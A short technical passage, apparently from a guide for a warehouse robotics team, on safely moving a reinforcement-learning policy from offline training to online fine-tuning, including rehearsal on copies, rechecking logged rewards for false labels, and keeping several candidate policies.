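A policy with a good offline score may still be unsafe to train online. The team should first test the frozen policy with both sampled actions and its most likely actions. The team should then rehearse the switch to online learning on copies of the policy and critic, using the same fine-tuning code, exploration settings and logged data as in deployment. A few thousand updates in a simulator or a fenced-off area can reveal problems that no test of a frozen policy would show. If motor wear is likely, the rehearsal should include it.

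The team can also check the rewards directly. If a formula determines the rewards, the team can recompute them from the original sensor records and compare the results with the log. If people labelled the outcomes, the team can recheck a random sample, although this often misses rare tampering. When 0.1% of the labels are false, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no false labels.

Choosing a policy by its offline score has a similar weakness, because the policy that performs best without further training may not perform best after fine-tuning. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make policies worse, and that the outcome varies with the algorithm, its settings and the environment. Its method therefore pretrains a varied set of policies and divides a limited budget of live interaction between testing and fine-tuning them. For the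 warehouse team, this means keeping several candidates until it has seen how each responds to the first live updates.
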